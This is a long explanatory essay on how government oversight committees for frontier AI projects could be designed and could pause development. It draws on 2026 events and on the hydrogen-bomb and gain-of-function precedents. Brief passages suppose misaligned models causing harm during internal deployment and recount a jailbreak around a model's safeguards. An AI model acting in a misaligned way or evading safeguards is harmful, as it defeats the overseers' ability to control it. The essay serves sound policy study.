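# Government oversight committees for frontier AI projects: how they are designed, what they decide, and how they would pause development

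## What an oversight committee decides, and what a pause is

An oversight committee for frontier AI reviews a frontier AI project and either advises on its main steps or decides them. A government appoints some or all of the committee's members. A frontier AI project trains and uses AI systems at least as capable as the best that exist, and may be run by a company, one government or several governments together. The project must obey the committee's decisions if they are binding, but whoever has the final say may ignore them if they are only advisory. Most such committees exist only on paper, in scenarios, policy proposals and draft treaties. Much of the interest in them concerns the power to order a pause. A pause stops some or all work on a system for a time, after which the work may resume.

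Private companies build frontier AI today, and in the United States their executives mostly decide what to train and when to release it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this arrangement "Light-Touch" and doubt it can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important militarily and economically. Events in 2026 have so far matched that forecast. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt, so readers might discount their pessimism about the alternatives, but the forecast about governments does not depend on that pessimism.

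In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on trade and security relations with China, called for the US government to take the lead itself. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, was to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. They asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority, with funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of other defence orders.

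The commissioners did not name anyone who could slow or cancel the project. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios that it would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. When asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that it was better for the American government to have the technology than the Chinese. Barnett and Scher list how a US national project could recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous as an open question, and an oversight committee is one possible answer.

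### How a committee differs from other overseers

A company's board of directors can also stop a project, and faster than any government, but the directors answer to the company and have no authority over its rivals. A regulator covers the rivals too, but it usually applies general rules to every firm above some threshold, whereas an oversight committee follows one project and judges each step on the evidence about that system. A regulator that licenses individual models works more like an oversight committee.

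Outside evaluators test models and report what they find. One is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the leading companies already give CAISI their models voluntarily, and proposes a testing window of two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber risk, the federal cybersecurity agency could help public bodies and companies strengthen their defences, but neither agency could hold back the model's release. An evaluator like this gives a committee evidence but does not make the decision.

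*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh for AI Futures, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, proposes a congressional Joint Select Committee on AGI. It would have its own staff and draw informed members from both houses, possibly for two years. It could hold hearings and subpoena the heads of AI companies, including for confidential information. Marsh argues that Congress has members with differing outlooks and more continuity than an executive whose priorities can change every four years, but concedes that it moves very slowly and that few members have the relevant background. A congressional committee can also only investigate, so Congress as a whole would have to pass a law to stop a project.

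### The decisions it could face

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Refusing then is less disruptive than refusing later, because nobody yet depends on the model. The committee also knows least at this stage, because it has to judge a model that does not yet exist from the behaviour of smaller or older ones.

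Once the model exists, the project's own staff can begin to use it, often for AI research. Outsiders may not know about this internal deployment; Marsh warns that a significant share of AGI development already takes place in secret. A committee that met only before public releases would miss this stage. Missing it would matter most for misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned model could do harm from its first day inside the project, whereas criminals need access to a model before they can misuse it.

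It is harder for a committee to notice when a project widens a model's permissions. A project may allow a model to read its code, then to write code, and eventually to launch experiments without a person's approval. Each change is small and none has an obvious date for a vote, so the committee has to decide in advance which changes it wants to see.

Release can also be partial. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Ball and Frazier, the company instead gave access to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. A committee facing such a model would decide who gets access and under what safeguards, which is more useful than deciding only whether to release it.

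The remaining decisions, to stop and to resume, need different evidence. A reasonable suspicion may justify a stop, but to resume, someone has to judge that the cause for worry has gone or never existed.

### Four kinds of pause

An *emergency halt* is an immediate stop, lasting hours or days, that someone orders before the facts are settled. It can cover anything that can be switched off, such as public access, the copies of the system running inside the project, or a training run. Because speed matters more than deliberation, the power to order a halt normally has to belong to one person, such as the head of the project or a designated official, and the committee reviews the order afterwards. The halt ends when investigators clear the system, a time limit runs out, or a longer pause replaces it.

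The United States had something close to this in June 2026, though no committee took part. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality and switched both models off for everyone within hours. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

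The government believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, called the result a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls barring foreign employees could also shut out some of the researchers the company needs to fix the fault.

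Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards first. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Rozenshtein had called the original order "standardless", and its ending fits that description because it looks like the outcome of a negotiation, with no published test that Anthropic had to pass.

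A *hold at a checkpoint* takes effect without anyone ordering it. A checkpoint is a set point in development that the project may not pass without approval, such as the start of a large training run or the first internal use of a new model. Only the next step has to wait, and other work continues. The committee ends the hold by approving the step, usually after the project has submitted its evidence, perhaps as a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use). This is probably the easiest kind of pause to manage, because everyone can plan for it.

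A *standing moratorium* stops a whole class of work, with no end date, in every project the rule covers. A legislature can order one within its own borders, and states can agree on one by treaty. Barnett and Scher's "Halt" is the fullest version, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that it can go on without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades. They distinguish the Halt from an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping on demand, and argue that the world should build the Off Switch now even if people disagree about using it. That limited claim seems right, because someone who expects never to need a moratorium can still want the ability to call one.

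A *capability ceiling* is an upper limit on how capable AI systems may be. Work below the limit continues, including commercial use and safety research, and only work that would exceed it stops. Regulators can set a ceiling for their own country, or governments can agree on one together, and the restriction ends gradually as they raise the ceiling. Enforcing a ceiling depends on measuring capability, but developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a ceiling needs either a margin of safety or tests during training.

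All four take time, which is limited for a project with rivals. Its lead is the amount of time by which it is ahead of the nearest one. Marsh describes a strategy of building a US lead of a year or more and then "burning" it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If a project pauses alone for longer than its lead, a rival will overtake it, and that rival's precautions may be worse. This is the usual argument for international pauses over national ones and, inside a national project, for not pausing at all.

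### The default and the burden of proof

Committees sometimes fail to reach a decision, so their rules must set a default for whether the work continues or stops when that happens.

Suppose a committee of ten must decide whether a new model may continue doing AI research inside the project. Five members are alarmed by its behaviour in tests and five are not, so the outcome depends on the default. The model continues if a majority is needed to stop it, but stops if a majority is needed to let it continue. Requiring a supermajority to depart from the default makes the default even stronger. Under a two-thirds rule, seven members must vote to depart from it, so any four can keep it in place.

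The default also determines which side has the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The project has to show that its system is safe if work stops by default, but if work continues by default, the worried members have to show that the system is dangerous, and the project holds most of the evidence they need.

The amount of proof a checkpoint requires matters as much as who has to provide it. Anthropic argued in June that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases across the industry would essentially cease. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument holds, because a checkpoint with a standard that nobody can meet is in effect a moratorium.

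### Where the power comes from

A committee can compel only what its legal footing allows. The possible footings are contract, emergency economic law, statute and treaty.

*Contract* is the route Kuiken had in mind. A government that pays for a project can write checkpoints, inspections and a committee with a veto into the terms without new regulatory law. But the terms bind only those who sign. A company can decline the work, and one that breaks the terms mainly risks losing money and future business. The government can also try to change terms it has already accepted. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract with Anthropic that ruled out using the company's models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in February he threatened to use the Defense Production Act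 if Anthropic did not give way.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, is the *emergency economic law* that comes up most often in plans for a national AI project. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the powers in the Act's Title I. The president can require a company to fill government orders first, which is routine. The president can also make a company accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities", but the allocation power has barely been used since the Korean War. It is debatable whether any of these powers could force a company to supply its model without the usual restrictions. Forcing it to retrain the model looks harder, since a retrained model resembles a new product, and the order might also infringe the company's right to free speech. Title III covers loans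 and purchases. Title VII lets the government demand information, and President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump later rescinded that order.

These powers mostly let the government get things made or find things out. Ball and Frazier conclude that none of them clearly supports compulsory vetting of models, let alone a halt to development. The allocation power comes closest, since a president might try to use it to direct chips or data centres away from a project, but that would stretch a clause with little precedent behind it. The government also cannot take over a company under the Act, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A threat may still work even if an order would fail in court, and Rozenshtein suspects that the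 legal uncertainty was part of Hegseth's leverage.

The Act is also an unreliable basis for a committee. It lapsed in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law from early September, extends it to 11 December 2026. A bill to renew it for five years would let the president use the Title I priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved that bill 41 to 0 in April.

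The executive can also use export controls immediately, and the June order showed that they can take a model offline within hours. But export controls govern what foreigners may receive, so they offer no clear way to stop American staff from training a model in the United States. Lawyers also disagree about whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet is receiving an export.

Unlike these improvised powers, a *statute* passed by Congress could create a committee, make its decisions binding on every project in the country, set the checkpoints and the default, and give companies a right of appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process of this kind. On the day it switched off its models, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts". However, Congress may take years to act, and American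 law gives a committee little power over a project in China.

Only a *treaty* deals directly with foreign rivals. It binds states, which must bind their companies through domestic law, and it cannot compel a state that stays out or withdraws. Marsh identifies two fears that could make a deal between the United States and China fail: that the other side has hidden chips, and that it is using its declared chips to train models beyond the agreed terms. The proposed remedies are a registry that records where AI chips are and who owns them, and equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models, so that it cannot train new ones. Marsh wants work on both to start before any negotiation, because China is building up its own chip supply and there is more computing power to find and count each year.

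## The committees that advised on the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945 to 1952

Between 1945 and 1952, the United States government asked several expert committees for advice on the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. Their advice was not binding, and fear of a foreign rival strongly influenced what the government did with it. These committees are probably the best-documented precedent for an oversight committee on a strategic technology.

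### The Interim Committee and the atomic bomb

Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up and chaired the Interim Committee in May 1945, about two months before the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the other members were Stimson's assistant George Harrison, Ralph Bard of the Navy, William Clayton of the State Department, the science administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, and James Byrnes, who represented President Truman. Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, all physicists from the project, advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. According to the museum, the committee created the panel partly to appease project scientists who were uneasy about using the bomb.

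The committee's stated purpose, quoted in a Stanford University timeline, covered wartime controls, publicity, and post-war research and legislation, but not whether to use the bomb. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Stimson thought that question was for himself and General George Marshall to take to the president. The committee nevertheless advised on how to use the bomb, and most members took for granted that it would be used. They recommended that the United States use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

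The main dissent came from the project's Chicago laboratory, after Arthur Compton briefed the staff there on 2 June. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive site, a group led by the physicist James Franck responded with a report that called for international control of atomic energy. The group included the physicist Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The Franck Report, dated 11 June, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and could ruin the chance of international control. The group wanted to demonstrate the bomb to Japan first.

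Franck took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was away. Compton attached a note complaining that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save. The Nuclear Museum says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. The Interim Committee had made its recommendation before Franck's group finished writing.

The four physicists did receive copies. On 16 June Compton, Lawrence and their two colleagues replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

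Szilard had already tried to reach Truman in May, but the president's appointments secretary sent him to Byrnes, who sat on the Interim Committee. In July about seventy Chicago scientists signed Szilard's petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing. In each attempt, the dissenters had to go through officials or scientists who had already made up their minds.

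### The Soviet test and the push for a "Super"

The hydrogen bomb was harder to judge because it did not yet exist. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium would make the explosion larger without limit. Hardly anyone was working on it. *In Any Light*, a history by Galison and Bernstein (1989), cites a count by Edward Teller, the physicist most devoted to the weapon, that three senior physicists had spent a combined total of about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949.

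In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, carried out in August. On 5 October Lewis Strauss proposed in a memorandum an effort on the Super comparable to the Manhattan Project. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme. He took the memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and had a copy passed to Truman. Lawrence, Teller and the physicist Luis Alvarez also lobbied for the Super, so the president and Congress had heard the case for the hydrogen bomb before the government's official advisers met to discuss it.

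### The General Advisory Committee's report

Those advisers made up the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers whom the president appointed to give the AEC technical advice. Oppenheimer, the chairman, and seven other members met in Washington at the end of October. Seaborg, the ninth, was in Europe but had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude the country should not build the bomb.

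The AEC asked how many existing bombs a Super would be worth (two, five or fifty) and what it would require in scientists, facilities and money. The members heard from a diplomat, physicists and the military. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the weapon's chief value was "psychological", according to the diary of the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal.

Several members changed their minds during the debate. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. On Saturday, 29 October, Fermi thought the country had to explore it, and the physicist Isidor Rabi sided against Conant, the bomb's firmest opponent. By Sunday none of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. Lilienthal believed that without Conant they might have favoured one.

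The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing the Super within five years at better than even, given a concerted effort. But the members knew of no experiment short of a full test that could show whether a design worked, and they could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs. They also thought it would carry the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. The same report urged the AEC to study expanding production of fissionable material and to step up work on atomic weapons for battlefield use, so the committee was not advising disarmament.

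The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them (Conant, Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley) signed a majority annex that called for an unqualified commitment never to produce the hydrogen bomb. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. They also hoped that renouncing the weapon would set an example.

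In a minority annex, Fermi and Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their policy was still more cautious than the majority's, because they wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and their own commitment depended on the Soviet reply. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors because the United States could probably detect another country's test from a distance.

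In effect, the six-member majority proposed a unilateral moratorium with no condition for ending it, while Fermi and Rabi proposed a moratorium that would lapse if the Soviet Union refused to join. Galison and Bernstein fault both groups for not arguing the central point, whether the United States would need the bomb if the Soviets had one. The majority never challenged Fermi and Rabi's view that it would, and Fermi and Rabi never explained why.

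### How the decision reached Truman

In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that it ordinarily took full responsibility for developing new types of weapons, after consulting the Defense Department. It left the decision on the hydrogen bomb to him because it considered the implications so far-reaching.

The Atomic Energy Commission's members also split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls first, then develop the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Smyth, a physicist, argued that a decision not to proceed is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, an argument that applies to pauses in general.

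The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) replied on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. McMahon attacked the moral argument in a letter to Truman. He wrote that one Super might scorch 1,000 square miles, but that 143 fission bombs might do the same, and he saw no ethical difference between the two.

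DuBridge used similar arithmetic against the Super. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only about a hundred times the area. He reckoned that thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and reactor time that could have made material for four more. Allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same cost.

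Truman meanwhile gave the question to a three-member committee of the National Security Council: Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Lilienthal opposed the bomb and Johnson supported it, which left Acheson with the deciding vote. After talking to Oppenheimer, Acheson asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

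The committee's three members met only twice. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the committee's staff never studied the Fermi-Rabi idea and that nobody seems to have asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate on it. Truman had ordered officials and scientific advisers not to discuss the subject in public. The advisers obeyed, while the bomb's supporters went on lobbying through Congress and the Pentagon.

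On 31 January 1950 the committee recommended going ahead, with Lilienthal's reluctant agreement. Acheson had wanted a clause postponing the decision on producing the bomb, but dropped it when Johnson objected. The meeting with Truman lasted seven minutes. According to Bundy, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. Framing the decision this way left the burden of proof with the opponents, who could not show that the Soviet Union would fail or hold back.

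Acheson's clause would have created a checkpoint between finding out whether the bomb worked and manufacturing it. Within six weeks, news broke that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had spied for the Soviet Union, and on 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to build the weapon. He could still have approved them with the clause in place, but the committee would have had a reason to meet again.

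### The 1952 proposal to postpone the test

The advisers' technical doubts about the original design proved sound. In 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and by Fermi indicated that its reaction would die out. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found another approach, which used radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fuel. Opposition among the scientists then faded. Oppenheimer, who later called the new design "technically sweet", supported it at a conference that June. The government scheduled the first large test for 1 November 1952.

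In 1952 a State Department panel on disarmament proposed postponing the first hydrogen bomb test. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists its five members: Oppenheimer, Bush, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Allen Dulles of the CIA. Bundy worked with the panel and sent Dulles the minutes of its June meeting with a letter in July (*Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, 1952), so his later account is partly an insider's.

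The argument for waiting resembled Fermi and Rabi's. Nobody could be sure of having a thermonuclear weapon without testing it, and a large test was hard to hide. Two governments could therefore agree not to test, and each could check on the other without sending inspectors. Bush saw that such an agreement had to come before the first test, because afterwards one side would already have what the agreement was meant to prevent. The device weighed about eighty tons and was not a usable weapon. Officials expected to need roughly eighteen months after a successful test to add bombs to the stockpile, so postponing the test would not have reduced the existing arsenal.

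Bush took the argument privately as far as Acheson, who would not try to change a plan with so much technical success and political support behind it. The Defense Department was pushing the other way. One memorandum from early 1952, in the State Department records, said it would be "disastrous" if the Russians developed a deliverable stock of such weapons first. The panel was also badly placed because it advised a department that did not run the test. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. Truman did hear a separate suggestion to wait until after the presidential election, three days after the test date, but he thought that would let politics into a matter of national security, and the test took place on schedule.

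### Was the advice wrong?

The Soviet Union set off its own thermonuclear explosion in August 1953, nine months after the American test. Strauss thought this vindicated Truman, because if the United States had waited for the Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up.

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the second American weapons laboratory, tested that claim in 1975 in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in Scientific American. In his worst plausible case, the United States did nothing until August 1953, and the Soviet Union tested a full-sized superbomb in 1955, as it did in fact. Debris from the Soviet test in August 1953 would have shown at once that the explosion was partly thermonuclear. American scientists would then have started work with much better computers than they had in 1950, and the United States would have had far more fission bombs than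 the Soviet Union to deter an attack in the meantime. In York's more hopeful case, the Soviets would have had no American test to spur them on and would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to test a superbomb. York concluded that the committee's advice was basically correct.

Bundy accepted York's technical argument but disagreed with him about the politics. He thought a president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then watched the Soviets test one would have suffered badly for it politically. Bundy believed Truman chose rightly between the options presented to him, but that there were too few of them. Nobody offered Truman a ban on thermonuclear tests that would have let both sides continue theoretical work.

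The majority's claim that the country could safely wait holds up fairly well, but its hope of leading by example does not. Bundy found no evidence of Soviet hesitation, and neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect any. The minority's plan did not depend on that hope, because it included what the president should do if the Soviets refused. It is impossible to know whether Stalin would have agreed, though it seems unlikely. But the United States would have lost little by asking, and the 1963 atmospheric test ban relied on the same kind of detection from a distance.

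### Would a binding vote have changed the outcome?

A binding vote of the General Advisory Committee would have stopped the crash programme on 30 October 1949, but it is less clear that the halt would have lasted. By late January Smyth was hinting to Congress that he might support the bomb and Pike had become unsure of his view, so the AEC's majority against it was weakening without any order from above. McMahon's committee wanted the weapon and could have sought a change in the law. The military wanted it too, and 73 percent of respondents approved in a poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement.

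The president also controlled appointments. The terms of Fermi, Rowe and Seaborg ended in 1950, and one of their three replacements, the chemist Willard Libby, had backed the Super. McMahon's chief aide wanted supporters of the Super to fill the AEC's vacancies as well. If the committee had held a veto, there would presumably have been more pressure to fill it with supporters.

Even so, a veto would have delayed the decision and forced someone to override it openly. The delay might have been useful, because public support for the bomb was qualified. In a March 1950 poll, 68 percent wanted to seek international control before proceeding, though most expected the attempt to fail. Advisory status was therefore one of several causes of the outcome. Secrecy and the lack of a worked-out alternative probably mattered as much. The same advisers had usually got their way on technical questions, where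 their advice wasn't binding either. They lost when the question became strategic and officials with larger constituencies took it over.

### What opposition cost Oppenheimer

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb came to treat Oppenheimer's advice against it as a reason to distrust him. By early 1951 Strauss was telling Dean, by then chairman of the AEC, that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the programme. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, ruled that charge irrelevant. But he also wrote that advisers in this field should have a "genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive capabilities, a standard that Bundy observed President Eisenhower would not have met.

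The charges went well beyond the bomb, and no other signatory of the 1949 report lost a clearance over it, so the hearing is an imperfect measure of how much dissent can harm an adviser. Conant may also have suffered for his dissent. He lost an election for the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences, and the chemist Wendell Latimer, who supported the Super, told the FBI that he had helped to defeat Conant. Future advisers could still conclude that a recorded "no" might end a career, and a committee whose members believe this is less likely to vote for a pause.

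### How far the comparison with AI holds

The hydrogen bomb had no foreseeable peaceful use, and the government owned the whole project. If the United States had renounced the bomb, it would have lost a weapon but no revenue or customers. People already use and pay for frontier AI, so a committee halting a frontier AI project would face pressure from more groups to let it continue.

Verification is also harder for frontier AI. The Fermi-Rabi plan could work in theory because a bomb programme had to test a large thermonuclear explosion, which other countries could detect. A training run leaves no debris for foreign aircraft to collect, and internal deployment is hard to see from outside.

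The danger is also different. The advisers of 1949 feared what governments would do with a bomb that worked as designed, whereas a misaligned AI system would itself be a source of harm. Nuclear scientists had a similar worry in 1942, when Teller's first rough equations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations that summer ended the worry, because they understood the physics well enough to get an answer. Nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for a frontier model, so an AI committee would have to decide without knowing whether the model itself would cause harm.

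## Pauses in biology and medicine: the gain-of-function funding pause and clinical trial monitoring boards

Biology and medicine offer examples of pauses that took effect, unlike the one that opponents of the hydrogen bomb sought. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some virus research until it had a policy for reviewing such work, and the pause lasted more than three years. Clinical trials use a much narrower method, in which a small independent board examines results as they accumulate and recommends stopping the trial if they cross a threshold that statisticians set before it began.

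### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, often to learn how natural strains might evolve. Supporters expect earlier warning of pandemics and better vaccines, while critics fear a laboratory accident or misuse of the published results. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) explains that the risks are hard to calculate and that scientists disagree about the benefits. The field had already tried a voluntary pause in January 2012, when 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop for 60 days, and that pause lasted a year.

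The U.S. government's funding pause began on 17 October 2014. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, attributed the pause to recent safety incidents at government laboratories. The government withheld new money from projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). It could only ask researchers with existing grants or private money to stop.

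The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH first applied the pause to 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that when the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said the new policy was not a significant shift, because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. An exemption for emergencies is sensible, but the agencies that funded the research also decided what counted as urgent.

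### What the advisers recommended and how the pause ended

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts, to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function studies and to recommend a general approach to evaluating proposals (Kanabrocki, 2016, *NSABB Working Group Draft Report*). The government did not ask the board whether any of the paused projects could resume.

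The NSABB set up two working groups and met in public five times between October 2014 and January 2016 (NSABB, 2016). It spent the first seven months deciding how the risk assessment should be carried out. NIH then commissioned the assessment from a contractor, along with an ethical analysis. The board met on 24 May 2016 to finalise its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). It concluded that only a small subset of the research, on pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, needed extra review before funding. It wanted people with varied expertise to carry out that review, and an outside advisory body to keep the system open to public scrutiny. It also thought some studies should not go ahead because the possible benefits could not justify the risks.

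The government had expected to spend six months getting advice and three more writing a policy. The advice took nineteen months and the policy almost nineteen more. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework on 19 December. NIH lifted the pause the same day with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

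The delay was partly due to how officials had defined the end of the pause. It would end when the government adopted a new policy, and nothing would happen if the government missed its own target. Researchers could not shorten the pause by showing that an experiment was safe unless they could also show that it was urgent. Letting the pause continue by default favoured caution but removed most of the pressure on officials to finish the policy.

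### What the review framework did

Under the 2017 framework, a funding agency referred the riskiest proposals to a panel within HHS, which weighed their risks and benefits before the agency decided whether to fund them. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts who had taken part in the discussions welcomed the framework, though some said it left open how to publish the results responsibly.

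The panel is usually said to have reviewed three projects in its first five years. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that it reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The number may be low because researchers proposed few dangerous experiments, or because agencies referred few of them to the panel. Critics suspect the second reason. Their main example is research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH funded during the pause and the panel never reviewed. NIH officials maintained that this work did not meet the definition.

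Outsiders could not easily judge whether the panel was impartial, because HHS did not publish its members' names. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated" in its test for referring a proposal. Program staff had to interpret the phrase themselves when deciding whether to refer their own agency's projects for a review that might block them. Because the panel reviewed only the proposals it was sent, even an impartial panel could have missed most of the relevant work.

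### The order of 2025 and a second pause

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order also started a second pause. In June, NIH announced that it would terminate support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others.

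Both sides objected to NIH's choice of projects. It suspended about 40 awards in July 2025, and Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. The microbiologists' society ASM (2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions included research "long recognized as essential to public health". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who had praised the order, complained to Britschgi that virology staff had failed to report even obvious cases. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's account that staff at its infectious disease institute cut the list on their own judgment and that NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list. As with the 2017 framework, much depended on the employees who decided what to report.

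The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025 but did not appear until 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single new body of officials and experts without conflicts of interest must review work that might qualify. It should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, but the funding agency decides. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work falls outside the rules. This partly fixes a weakness of the 2017 panel, which saw only what agencies sent it.

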